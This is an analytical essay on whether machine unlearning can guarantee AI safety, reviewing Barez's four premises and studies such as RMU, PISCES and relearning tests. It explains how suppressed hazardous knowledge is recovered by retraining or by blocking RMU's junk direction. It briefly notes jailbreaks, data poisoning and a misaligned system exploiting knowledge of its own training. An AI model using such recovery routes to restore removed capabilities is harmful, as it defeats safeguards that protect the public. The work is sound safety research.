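# Fazl Barez on the limits of unlearning as a safety guarantee

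## What unlearning is and what Barez says it cannot guarantee

Machine unlearning is the practice of changing a trained AI model so that it loses chosen knowledge or behaviour and keeps the rest. Most of the early work responded to privacy law, especially the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which lets people demand that companies delete their personal data. Safety researchers later adopted unlearning to remove knowledge from models that could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer system. Fazl Barez, who leads an AI safety group at the University of Oxford, and various co-authors have argued that unlearning cannot by itself guarantee that a model is safe.

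What a model has learned is stored in its weights. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* defines these as numerical parameters that determine the model's behaviour by adjusting how it prioritises different aspects of its input. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and retrain. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the model makes few errors on a finite set of examples. Developers hope that the model will also do well on examples it has not seen, and *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word "learning" for that wider success. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a comparatively small dataset.

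Suppose a company has trained a model on a million recipes from the web, and a baker who published one of them, for a walnut cake, now wants it withdrawn. Training has spread the effect of that page over many weights and mixed it with the effects of other pages, which is why Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, warn against thinking of a model as a database with deletable entries. The company could remove the page from its collection and train a new model from scratch, but for the largest models this is often prohibitively expensive. Unlearning is a cheaper alternative in which an algorithm adjusts the weights of the existing model. The company gives the algorithm a forget set, meaning the texts or examples that represent what the model should lose (here, the baker's page).

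### Suppression and deletion

Suppose the company then asks the model for the baker's cake and gets a refusal. The weights may no longer hold the recipe (deletion), or they may still hold it while the model has stopped showing it (suppression). The two look the same from outside. The difference appears when somebody rephrases the question, intervenes in the model's inner workings or fine-tunes it, because a suppressed recipe can return without anyone supplying it again. Relearning is the return of unlearned knowledge or performance after further training. Tamper resistance is the amount of further training it takes to undo a safeguard built into the weights.

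Much of what researchers call unlearning acts on a model's outputs or on the computation that leads to them. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, sort the methods by intent. Some lower the probability of the unwanted words, some replace one answer with another, some train the model to reply that it does not know, and some add a filter without changing the model's weights. Others scramble the model's internal activity. The best known of these is RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which pushes the model's activity on hazardous text towards a fixed random direction. Its inventors published it in 2024 with WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A lower WMDP score counts as success, but Yoon and colleagues object that such a score measures how far a capability has been suppressed and is not evidence that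 the model now resembles one that never had the data.

In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish suppression from deletion in image classifiers. They count a class of images, such as birds, as deleted only if the internal features that mark it are gone from every layer of the network. To test this, they took a model that had unlearned birds, pushed the bird features in one inner layer back towards their original values and well beyond them, and checked whether the remaining layers recognised birds again. For eight of the twelve unlearning methods they tried, accuracy on birds rose above 80% for at least one layer, in most cases from zero. For a method that resets whole layers, accuracy stayed at zero throughout. The test favours a finding of suppression because it supplies information from the original model. Recovery shows that the later layers can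 still use the features, but not whether the earlier layers still produce them. Language models may also store knowledge differently from image classifiers.

### Data removal and capability control

The baker wants data removal, which means undoing the influence of identifiable training examples. This aim has an exact standard of success: the model that the company would have got by training from scratch without the page. Training involves chance, for example in the order of the examples, so the standard compares probabilities. In the definition that Triantafillou and colleagues take over from earlier work, an unlearning method meets it if, for every set R of possible weights,

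Pr[unlearned model in R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[retrained model in R] + δ,

and the same holds with the two models swapped. The numbers ε and δ set the tolerance. At zero for both, nobody could tell the unlearned model from the retrained one by any statistical test. With ε at 0.1 and δ at zero, no outcome is more than about a tenth likelier for one than for the other.

A model can fully meet this standard and still give good instructions for a walnut cake, because the collection includes other walnut cake recipes. The method has to remove only the knowledge that the baker's page added. The model will lose her recipe if it was unlike any other in the collection, but very little will change if it was a common one.

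Suppose that an allergy clinic wants a kitchen assistant that cannot help anyone bake with walnuts. The clinic wants capability control, which means preventing a model from being able to do a kind of task, however it might come to do it. The baker's page is only a sample of what the model must unlearn. Unlearning a whole concept instead of single training examples is called concept erasure. The target Triantafillou and colleagues set for such cases is a model that never trained on any example of the concept, though they concede that nobody may be able to list all the examples. Even that target falls short of what the clinic wants, because a model that never trained on walnut cakes might still know about sponge cakes and about walnuts, and could combine the two.

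Somebody must also decide what the forbidden task includes. Yoon and colleagues give the example of a request to forget bomb-making, which could cover only step-by-step instructions or a good deal of ordinary chemistry as well. That is a policy choice that no dataset settles. Yoon and colleagues would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for data removal, while Triantafillou's group would call data removal "untraining" and use "unlearning" for the removal of concepts. Both groups hold that success at removing particular examples is no evidence of success at the broader task.

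*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025), the central paper in Barez's case, relies on the same contrast. It treats knowledge, such as a fact or a pattern, as relatively localised, and capabilities as the product of many pieces of knowledge working together, spread more widely through the weights. Tracing what to remove is therefore harder for general knowledge that many texts share than for single training examples, and harder still for skills that no particular text taught. The paper also sets a demanding goal that, taken literally, requires deletion. After unlearning, a system should "no longer exhibit or retain" what the forget set demonstrates. Elsewhere the paper uses the looser phrase "suppression or removal", so a method that only suppresses knowledge can count as unlearning under that wording and still miss the stated goal.

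### How the position developed

Barez is sceptical about unlearning, but he also works on it. He leads the Technical Safety and Governance Lab in Information Engineering at Oxford, and his university profile page, *Fazl Barez*, lists the reliable removal of dangerous capabilities among his current projects. In 2024–2025 he was a research consultant to the alignment team at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

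In January 2024, Lo, Cohen and Barez reported an experiment in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*. Small language models regained a concept soon after the researchers had disabled the neurons most associated with it and retrained the models. They concluded that permanent removal is difficult and that developers should watch for concepts coming back. Barez also spoke about unlearning that year, in a talk recorded as the Foresight Institute's *Unlearning in Large Language Models @ Intelligent Cooperation Workshop 2024* and in a seminar on 21 August at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore. At the seminar, according to NTU's *Visiting Researcher Talk* (2024), he stressed how hard it is to keep models from relearning undesirable concepts.

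"Open Problems" followed on 20 January 2025 and widened the argument from relearning to the use of unlearning for safety in general. The paper has nineteen authors. Its contribution note credits Barez with conceiving and leading the project and writing most of the manuscript, while several others gave feedback or helped with editing, so the paper is good evidence of his view, though not his alone. He spoke for himself when he presented it in Singapore that May. According to the summary in NTU's *Visiting Researcher Talk* (2025), he warned that unlearning alone could not be a "silver bullet", that a model may recombine what it has kept into dangerous insights, that unlearning can harm useful abilities, and that its success is hard to assess.

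In the same month he co-authored *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025), which called existing erasure "often shallow" and introduced PISCES, a method that edits the parameters that encode a concept. The paper reported that PISCES was harder to reverse than rival methods. In a survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe PISCES favourably but write that even it may leave some capability within reach of certain prompts, and that fine-tuning and pruning neurons suppress concepts without eliminating them. They also discuss data filtering, which removes hazardous texts from the data before training. The survey says that mechanistic interpretability, the study of models' internal workings, does not offer "a standalone guarantee of safety". That statement is about interpretability rather than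 unlearning, but it extends the caution to tools that might make unlearning more precise.

### The claim and its four premises

"Open Problems" concludes that unlearning is "one component in a broader safety framework, not a complete solution". This leaves open that unlearning can reduce risk, and the paper recommends further work on it for data removal, alongside a search for other approaches to capability control. Barez disputes offering unlearning as proof that a model cannot do harm, but not using it as one safeguard among several.

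Barez and colleagues find that unlearning hazardous knowledge has limited effect even when the removal succeeds, because a model may reconstruct what was removed. Much of this knowledge is dual-use, meaning it has both beneficial and harmful uses. A security engineer, for example, needs to know the same software flaws as an attacker. For jailbreaks, the prompts and tricks that get a model past its safety rules, they see promise in using unlearning to undo specific weaknesses, such as the effects of poisoned training data. But they doubt that it can prevent jailbreaks in general, since some arise from functions that the system needs.

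They are more sceptical about value alignment, the attempt to bring a model's conduct into line with human preferences. They regard alignment as a property that emerges from everything a model knows and can do, so removing selected knowledge cannot reliably correct it. But they suggest that new methods might usefully remove a model's knowledge of its own situation, such as how its developers train it, which a misaligned system could exploit. They call privacy the most viable use, because a request to delete personal data names particular items. Even here they offer no guarantee, since existing checks give only probabilities, while the law tends to assume that data are either deleted or not.

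The case against relying on unlearning alone comes down to four premises:

1. Knowledge that developers have removed from a model often returns.
2. A model can rebuild a dangerous capability from knowledge that it was allowed to keep.
3. Removing dangerous knowledge also damages useful knowledge and other safeguards.
4. Present tests cannot confirm that a removal has succeeded.

These are separate reasons for the conclusion, and some may last longer than others. The paper attributes the return of knowledge and the weakness of tests largely to existing techniques, so better methods could in principle fix both. It calls the rebuilding of capabilities an inherent limitation, which would remain even if a method permanently deleted every targeted fact. Damage to useful knowledge is a drawback but doesn't by itself make a model unsafe, since a model could be both safe and useless. It matters for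 a safety guarantee because it can weaken the model's safeguards. In the paper's example, a model that has lost its detailed understanding of security flaws may fail to recognise and avoid similar flaws in a new setting.

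## Whether removed knowledge comes back

Barez's own evidence that removed knowledge returns begins with the pruning experiment of January 2024. Lo and colleagues fine-tuned three small language models (DistilBERT, with 66 million parameters, DistilGPT2, with 82 million, and GPT-2) to find names in news reports and label them as people, places, organisations or miscellaneous. To find the neurons (the individual units in a model's layers) that responded most to place names, they ranked neurons by how much their average activity on place names differed from their average activity on other words. They then pruned the top half, setting those neurons' weights to zero, and retrained the models.

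They scored the models by F1, which combines precision (the share of the names a model marks that are correct) with recall (the share of the true names that it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is low if either precision or recall is low. In DistilBERT, averaged over three runs, pruning cut F1 from 0.937 to 0.034. After two epochs of retraining (an epoch is one pass through the training data), F1 was back to 0.915, and after eight it was 0.928. In a single run on place names alone, pruning cut F1 from 0.959 to 0.049, and two epochs of retraining brought it back to 0.941.

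Lo and colleagues propose that the concept moved. In the original DistilBERT, the last two layers had the largest shares of neurons responsive to place names, but after retraining an earlier layer had the largest share. The neurons that came to respond to place names also tended to have responded to similar words before. One neuron that originally responded to "Bronze" and "Egyptian" came to respond to "Damascus" and "Maltese" too. The researchers describe such neurons as primed for relearning, though they warn that the link between a neuron's old and new concepts is loose. Their measure also ranks neurons only relative to each other, so once the top half is removed, some of the remaining neurons must rank highest, whatever the model has relearned.

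The experiment is weak evidence that the knowledge had survived, because the retraining used the same labelled news reports as the original fine-tuning. The English training set has 7,140 labelled place names. A model that had lost every trace of the concept could have learned it again from those labels, and the original models had needed only three epochs to learn the task. The baseline was a model with randomly pruned neurons, not one that had never learned to label places.

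Pruning also ruined performance on the whole task, though the aim was to remove one concept. Place names make up about 30% of the labelled names in the training set, so a model that had lost only those would have kept most of its score. DistilBERT lost nearly all of its score, and when the researchers pruned the neurons for people's names, the score again fell close to zero (0.037).

The DistilGPT2 results also cast doubt on whether the ranking found the neurons on which the task depended. Pruning the neurons for place names lowered the model's F1 only from 0.434 to 0.385, while pruning the same number at random lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219. Lo and colleagues take the slower recovery after random pruning as a sign that rapid recovery is specific to concept neurons, but the randomly pruned model had much more to regain. Both versions passed their starting scores, reaching 0.507 and 0.453,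 so they were still learning the task during retraining.

The experiment shows that a small network can regain a skill with half of its neurons gone. This matters to a developer who prunes a model and then keeps training it on data that contain the removed concept. The experiment doesn't show whether any of the original knowledge remained in the weights after pruning.

### Retraining without the answers

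Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that avoids teaching the model the answers. They start from a strict definition of removal. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If an unlearning method has removed the answer, the weights should give no clue to which year was the true one. In symbols,

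I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where Y is the answer, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another.

To estimate how much unlearned knowledge remains in a model's weights, Deeb and Roger collect facts that cannot be inferred from one another and apply an unlearning method to all of them. They then retrain the model on four-fifths of the facts and test it on the rest. Retraining may undo a general tendency to withhold facts of this kind, but it should not teach the model the held-out answers. If those answers return, the weights must still have held them after unlearning.

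Deeb and Roger tried three methods on Llama 3 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta. The first was RMU. The second, gradient difference, trains a model to do badly on the forget set and well on other text. The third trains it on wrong answers. They tested facts the model had learned in pretraining (the initial training on a vast body of text), using the years of major twentieth-century events, general exam questions, and WMDP questions they had filtered to reduce overlap. In each run, they retrained the model on 628 questions and tested it on 157.

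Their main measure, the recovery rate, is the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out questions after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. It was at least 88% for every method, counting only versions in which unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. The measure does not correct for guessing, which yields 25% on four-option questions. If the original model scored 70%, for instance, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 62%, or about four-fifths of the original model's margin above chance. When the researchers strengthened RMU on the set of years until accuracy on other material fell to 25%, retraining still brought most of the answers back.

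Deeb and Roger got a different result for some methods when they fine-tuned the model on invented people with random birthdays and then applied unlearning to those birthdays. In the first version of the experiment the birthdays returned as well, but a reviewer's comments led them to discover that some names appeared twice with different dates. After they corrected the error, the recovery rate was below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers, though it stayed high for RMU. A rate below 35% implies an accuracy below 35%, close to the 31.2% that a model with no knowledge of the birthdays reached after the same retraining. By this test, those two methods had worked. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. Hazardous knowledge mostly enters a model in pretraining, so they advise against relying on fine-tuned facts to judge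 an unlearning method.

The test is better at exposing suppression than at proving deletion, because a method that hid each fact in a separate part of the model could pass with all the facts still there. The test also requires facts that are independent of one another, so it is poorly suited to skills such as programming.

It is hard to ensure that the retraining questions are independent of the test questions. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, trained Phi-1.5 on 100 to 500 questions from TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors. Phi-1.5 is older than TOFU, so it could not have learned the answers before this training. Yet its accuracy also improved on TOFU questions outside the training set, apparently because the questions shared patterns that helped it guess. An evaluator who saw the same improvement in an unlearned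 model might mistake it for surviving knowledge. An evaluator may also make the opposite error and miss surviving knowledge by retraining on data in a different format from the unlearning data. Feng and colleagues found that relearning usually took fewer examples when the formats matched.

Deeb and Roger controlled for such leakage with the birthdays, where training on some dates taught the model almost nothing about the rest. They could not run the same control on Llama 3 for facts from pretraining, because the model already knew them, and recovery was high for those facts. Still, the exact years of unrelated events share few patterns that could help a model guess them, and the model recovered the years too. For knowledge from pretraining, their results support Barez's premise much better than his own pruning experiment does.

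### How RMU hides what it targets

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) wrote 3,668 four-option questions for *The WMDP Benchmark*. To avoid publishing a guide to weapons, they asked about knowledge that is a precursor, neighbour or component of the dangerous material itself. To check this approach, they held back 122 more sensitive biology questions. Both before and after unlearning, a model's scores on these were similar to its scores on the public questions.

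RMU fine-tunes a model to minimise the sum of a forget term and a retain term:

L = mean ‖h_new(hazardous text) − c·u‖² + α × mean ‖h_new(harmless text) − h_old(harmless text)‖².

h_new is the activity in one layer of the model during unlearning, and h_old is the activity in the same layer of the original model. The vector u is RMU's fixed random direction, c sets the target size of the activity along u, and α sets the weight of the retain term. The forget term makes activity on hazardous text so large and meaningless that later layers process it poorly. The retain term keeps activity on harmless text close to its original values.

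RMU did well by the usual scores. In Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model, accuracy fell from 63.7% to 31.2% on the biology questions and from 44.0% to 28.2% on the cybersecurity questions, while accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. Simple classifiers could not recover the answers from the model's internal activity, which Li and colleagues took as a sign that RMU does more than mask knowledge. But RMU alters only three layers, and they conceded that it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

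Li and colleagues also excluded later fine-tuning from the threats they meant to address. A company that keeps its weights private can let customers fine-tune a model, then apply unlearning before deploying it. The developer of an open-weight model cannot apply unlearning after users fine-tune their own copies, and Li and colleagues explicitly say that their work does not deal with relearning in that case. Evidence that RMU is reversible therefore does not refute their central claim, but it does count against using RMU as a guarantee for open weights.

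In *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* (2024), an informal research note, Andy Arditi and a collaborator examined the internal activity of the same Zephyr model. They found that on hazardous prompts RMU adds what they call "junk", a large burst of activity in a roughly constant direction, after which the model produces gibberish. When they blocked that direction, the model became coherent again and regained about 71% of the lost biology score (about 23 percentage points) and 45% of the lost cybersecurity score (about 7 points).

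This is stronger evidence of suppression than most relearning results, because nobody retrained the model. The intervention removed something from the model's activity and added no biology knowledge. But the title's "mostly" fits biology better than cybersecurity, where more than half of the loss remained. Arditi attributes the remainder to a deeper effect and suggests that RMU may have turned neurons that once helped with hazardous questions into sources of junk, although preliminary checks were inconclusive. A different intervention may also recover knowledge that this one did not. In a 2024 adversarial study that Feng and colleagues discuss, Łucki and colleagues recovered nearly all of the biology score that RMU had removed.

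### Methods built to resist relearning

Some researchers have tried to make removal harder to undo. RepNoise, a method from 2024, adds noise to a model's internal representations of harmful material so that later fine-tuning has less information to recover. Deeb and Roger applied their test to a model supplied by RepNoise's developers. By searching widely over training settings, they raised its accuracy to the level they got by fine-tuning the original model. They also point to Tampering Attack Resistance, another 2024 method, which trains a model to withstand fine-tuning. Its developers' own experiments showed that it was vulnerable to parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains only a small number of parameters and takes less computing power. Resistance to one fine-tuning method may therefore not extend to others.

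PISCES, the method that Barez developed with Gur-Arieh and colleagues, works on a model's MLP layers, which earlier research had linked to the storage of facts. The output of such a layer is a weighted sum of vectors,

MLP(x) = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … ,

where the vectors v are part of the model's weights and the numbers a depend on the text. One vector often mixes several concepts. PISCES therefore passes the vectors through a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that separates them into many features, each of which ideally stands for one idea. To find the features for Harry Potter, say, the researchers check which words each feature makes more or less likely, and then review the selection by hand. Wherever one of those features is strong in a vector, the method replaces its value with a negative one, rebuilds the vector and writes it back into the model.

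Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested PISCES on eleven concepts, including Harry Potter, guns, golf and uranium, with 50 open-ended questions for each. They then adapted Deeb and Roger's test, retraining each edited model on text about the concept after removing any passage that contained an answer. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of the original model's. The last column gives the share of the lost accuracy that returned, which for PISCES on Llama 3.1 8B is (65.4 − 7.7) / (100 − 7.7), or about 63%.

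| Model | Method | After erasure | After retraining | Share of loss regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | PISCES | 7.7% | 65.4% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RMU | 8.3% | 93.2% | 93% |
| Gemma 2 2B | PISCES | 14.3% | 51.5% | 43% |
| Gemma 2 2B | RMU | 21.8% | 79.4% | 74% |
| Gemma 2 2B | MEMIT | 16.1% | 52.1% | 43% |

PISCES and RMU removed about the same amount of knowledge from Llama, but much less of it came back after retraining with PISCES. On Gemma, MEMIT, an older method for editing individual facts, resisted retraining as well as PISCES did, but it left the model with 57% of its original MMLU score, against 97% for PISCES. That loss would rule MEMIT out in practice. Some of the recovery may be new learning, since an article about golf can help a model guess facts about golf that the article leaves out. That would inflate the recovery figures for every method, but it would not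 explain why PISCES did so much better than RMU under the same retraining.

Most of what PISCES removed from Llama came back. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that the method edits only the MLP layers, while other parts of a model may also store knowledge. PISCES also depends on the autoencoder having a clean feature for the concept. It worked best on subjects such as golf and baseball. It worked less well on uranium, which is closer to what a safety team would want to remove, and for which the researchers found no precise, coherent features.

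Barez and his co-authors are more generous to PISCES in their 2026 survey of interpretability. They write that it reduces accuracy on forbidden concepts to near-chance levels, and they contrast it with approaches that mainly suppress unwanted outputs. Their summary of its results omits the retraining figures. "Near-chance" is also an odd description of a score on open-ended questions, which have no options to guess among. The contrast with suppression is too sharp as well. If 63% of the lost accuracy can return after training on text without the answers, much of the knowledge was probably still in the weights. The method's full name, Precise In-parameter Suppression for Concept Erasure, describes this better. The survey illustrates the method by removing bomb-making knowledge from a simplified layer with two vectors, after which the layer's output contains no bomb-making features. This example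 explains what the edit is meant to do but doesn't test whether it lasts.

*Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow*, a 2026 paper, gives a further reason for caution about edits based on such features. Researchers suppressed a single feature for French in Google's Gemma 3, and the model largely stopped producing French but could still understand it. The finding may not apply to PISCES, which edits weights and usually targets several features at once. But an evaluation that only asks a model to produce answers would not detect that it still understands what it no longer produces. On resistance to retraining, the survey reports a more encouraging result from data filtering.

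## Whether removing knowledge removes a capability

Even if a developer could delete every targeted fact from a model's weights, so that retraining on other text would not bring them back, three of Barez's four premises would still hold. The model might rebuild a dangerous capability from the knowledge that remained, the deletion might damage useful knowledge and other safeguards, and somebody would still have to check what the model could do.

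### How harmless knowledge can add up

Barez and colleagues regard a capability as the product of many pieces of knowledge, possibly from different fields, so deleting one piece removes the capability only if the model cannot manage without it. Their example is a security exploit, meaning code or input that makes a program do something its owner did not intend. They give the example in a single line, so the steps described here are an illustration. If a developer deleted every text about exploits, the model would still know how programs store data and handle input, how to look for mistakes in code and how to test a change, because ordinary programming requires this knowledge. If a user then asked for an input that makes a certain program misbehave, a model that reasons well enough might arrive at an exploit without the deleted texts. The developer could prevent this by deleting the basic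 concepts too, but that would make the model useless to programmers.

The argument holds only if the individual pieces of knowledge are all worth keeping and the model can combine them. The second condition is more likely to hold as models get better at reasoning, so a deletion that was adequate for one model may be inadequate for its successor.

Barez and colleagues rank removal tasks from single training examples through general knowledge to capabilities. They add a level just below capabilities for knowledge whose safety depends on who is asking, such as the details of a software flaw.

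For knowledge that only some users can safely have, Barez and his co-authors call for access controls and suggest that unlearning techniques might provide them. But a model that gives one user information it withholds from another must still contain that information, so the techniques would be suppressing it rather than deleting it.

### Experiments on rebuilding removed facts

"Open Problems" says that models may develop new, harder-to-detect synthesis routes after unlearning knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it cites no study for this and contains no experiment on recombination. The next sentence, on models that compensate for lost capabilities, cites the pruning experiment by Lo and colleagues, which was about labelling names in news reports and is not evidence about chemistry.

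Other researchers have studied a simpler case, in which the removed fact follows from facts that the model keeps. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, invented 100 people, with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, and fine-tuned four language models on them. A model may forget that Wyatt Ross is Camila Flores's child, but the fact still follows if the model knows that Xavier Ross is Wyatt's father and Camila's husband. The researchers count a fact k as deeply unlearned only if

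k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R),

where K is the set of facts the model knew, U is the set it has lost, R is a set of deduction rules, and Ω is everything that follows from the remaining facts under those rules.

Wu and colleagues tried to remove 55 facts, one at a time, with four methods. On average, no method removed at least 80% of the facts needed to block the deduction while keeping at least 80% of the others. The best result kept 77% of the others, so the model lost roughly 160 unrelated facts when a single fact was removed. The more effective methods did better on the larger models. But the models learned the facts through fine-tuning, so the results may not apply to knowledge from pretraining, and the study used formal rules rather than the models to make the deductions.

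Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, tested unlearning on real encyclopedic facts. They questioned an unlearned model about related facts, then used a stronger model to judge whether the removed fact could be inferred from the answers. For example, after the fact that Mount Fuji is a volcano is removed, a model may still answer that the mountain has a crater and that volcanic activity forms craters. The researchers concluded that the usual tests overestimate forgetting. Their results indicate what a capable user could infer from a model's answers, but not whether the unlearned model would make the inference itself.

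Removing the supporting facts as well can damage the model's other knowledge and abilities. In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) chose 100 facts about Harry Potter characters that two recent models knew. They removed these target facts alone, then with every supporting fact they had found, and then with a small selection of supporting facts, chosen to break each chain of inference with the least damage. The table gives their results for gradient ascent, which trains a model to do badly on the forget set. Disruption runs from 0, if the model is as confident of the supporting chains as before, to 1. The next column gives the share of neighbouring facts on which the model's answer did not change, and BBH is a set of reasoning tasks.

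| Model | Facts removed | Disruption | Neighbouring facts | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | None | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.818 | 0.900 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets only | 0.799 | 0.885 | 0.816 | 0.894 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets and all support | 0.963 | 0.707 | 0.814 | 0.874 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets and selected support | 0.926 | 0.745 | 0.812 | 0.886 |
| Gemma 4 31B | None | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.760 | 0.814 |
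| Gemma 4 31B | Targets only | 0.552 | 0.888 | 0.748 | 0.740 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Targets and all support | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.738 | 0.000 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Targets and selected support | 0.690 | 0.905 | 0.756 | 0.698 |

Removing all the support severely damaged Gemma. Its perfect disruption score means little, because wrong answers count as disruption whatever their cause. Yet its MMLU score hardly changed, so a developer who checked for side effects with MMLU alone would have missed the damage. The damage depended on the model and the method, since Qwen lost much less and another method left Gemma with 0.790 on neighbouring facts and 0.706 on BBH. The selective approach avoided the worst losses but broke fewer chains, and it became less effective as the number of targets grew. On Qwen, average disruption across five methods fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200.

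Wang and colleagues measured whether supporting facts survived, not whether the model worked out the target from them. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) comes closer to testing this by questioning the unlearned models themselves. For five methods, including RMU, questions that required several steps of reasoning usually recovered more than direct ones. The authors take this as a sign that models reconstruct facts from related knowledge. But if the methods had only suppressed the facts, the indirect questions might have bypassed the suppression.

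*Unlearning as Ablation* (Yang, 2025) proposed a cleaner test, though to study scientific discovery rather than safety. An experimenter would remove a result, such as a well-known algorithm for searching text, along with everything that leads to it. The model would then have to derive the result from first principles, and hidden test cases would check its answer. Yang ran no experiment. The proposal is also stricter than the recombination argument requires, since that argument assumes the model keeps the ingredients. None of the experiments above is a direct test of that argument, which would delete a capability's specific knowledge, confirm the deletion, keep the ingredients and ask the model to do the task.

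### Facts that somebody has to measure

Recombination is more plausible in some subjects than in others. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) uses a distinction from earlier work between systematic facts, which follow from rules, and arbitrary facts, which a model must learn from observations. The fact that 2.345754 is less than 8.754 is systematic, while the year *The Shining* came out is arbitrary.

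Much of programming is systematic, and a model with the right tools can run code to test its ideas. AI models are also reaching new results in mathematics. Uzunoglu and colleagues mention a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and a construction in which the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow break down. Deleting a known technique is weak protection against a model that can invent new ones. But people often have to measure how a pathogen behaves or how well a reaction works under given conditions, and a model that has lost those measurements cannot recover them by logic alone.

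Even so, a model may be able to guess. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models to propose chemical formulas with specified properties and DNA changes with specified effects. The models found some correct answers that were more recent than their original training data, although they had trained on plenty of related examples. Such guesses come with errors. If a share γ of a model's plausible guesses is true, then the ratio of true guesses to false ones is

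γ / (1 − γ).

At γ = 0.1, a user gets nine false guesses for every true one and may need a laboratory to identify the true one. The recombination argument is therefore strongest for software and weaker for biology, where deleting measured facts could still slow an attacker down and require expertise.

### Knowledge that the user supplies

A user can also give a model the knowledge it lacks. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, point out that language models can use concepts that they meet for the first time in a prompt. In their illustration, a developer makes a model forget tigers but wants it to go on discussing cats and zebras, so it keeps the ideas "cat", "big" and "striped". A user who describes a big, striped cat has restored the tiger. In symbols,

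M(x) ≈ M′(prompt + x),

where M is the original model, M′ is the unlearned one and x is a question about the forgotten subject. The same would be true of a model that had never trained on tigers, which is the best result that data removal can achieve. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter what goes into and comes out of a model, though they expect filters to have limits of their own. They ran no experiments.

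Bogen and colleagues give cases in which a model would still help a user who can supply the knowledge it lacks, even though such a user needs less help. The user may have found a recipe for a toxic molecule elsewhere and need only an explanation of the difficult parts, or may lack one step that is harmless by itself. Models trained on filtered data can also use missing facts that they find in documents.

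Bogen and colleagues, who published a version of their paper at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2025, reach much the same conclusion as Barez through law and policy. They note that a high-school chemistry course contains enough to derive the formulas of toxic molecules, and that deleting all of it would be excessive. They also describe CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures. It can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse, because those pictures include people's own photographs of him. This shows how hard it is to find everything in a dataset that supports a concept, but it doesn't show that a model can build the concept from unrelated parts. The agreement between the papers is also less independent than it looks, because five of *UnUnlearning*'s nine authors also worked on the Bogen paper.

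Bogen and colleagues go further and ask what a regulator could reasonably expect. They warn policymakers not to hope for a model that can do "everything but X", but they think reasonable efforts may satisfy some laws even when the results are imperfect. Unlearning can be a useful safeguard without a guarantee. If it forces attackers to know which pieces to ask for, supply missing measurements and check the model's guesses, it may stop people with little expertise. Recombination counts against a claim that a model cannot do a task, but unlearning may still have made the task harder. A developer who claims that it has should measure how much harder.

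### What removal costs

Deleting dual-use knowledge also removes its good uses. For example, a model that no longer recognises software flaws may write code that contains them. Barez and colleagues call the conflict between removal and safeguards a practical dilemma, but they report no experiment showing how often it arises. A company that runs a model on its own servers can partly avoid the conflict by keeping the knowledge in a separate filter that checks the model's output, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot make users run the filter.

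Before he wrote about unlearning, Barez co-wrote *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023), a study of the side effects of model editing, which changes particular facts in a trained model. The researchers used ROME, a method that alters a single MLP layer, to make a version of GPT-2 place the Louvre in Rome. Afterwards, mentioning the Louvre was enough to make the model complete "Obama was born in" with "Rome".

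The standard test of the time, CounterFact, missed such effects because its questions about neighbouring facts did not mention the edited subject. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues built CounterFact+, which puts the edited statement before each question. The score is the share of questions on which the model gives the true answer a higher probability than the one the edit inserted. The scores for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, were as follows:

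| Version of GPT-J | CounterFact | CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Edited with ROME | 0.79 | 0.33 |
| Edited with MEMIT | 0.82 | 0.40 |

The unedited model also did worse on the new test, perhaps because models tend to repeat what they have just read, so the fair comparison is between the edited and unedited models on the same test. ROME appeared to lower the score by only 4 percentage points on the old test, but it lowered it by 30 on the new one. The study is only indirect evidence about unlearning, because the models were small by present standards and the edits inserted false facts instead of removing true ones. It still shows how a narrow test can make an imprecise intervention look precise.

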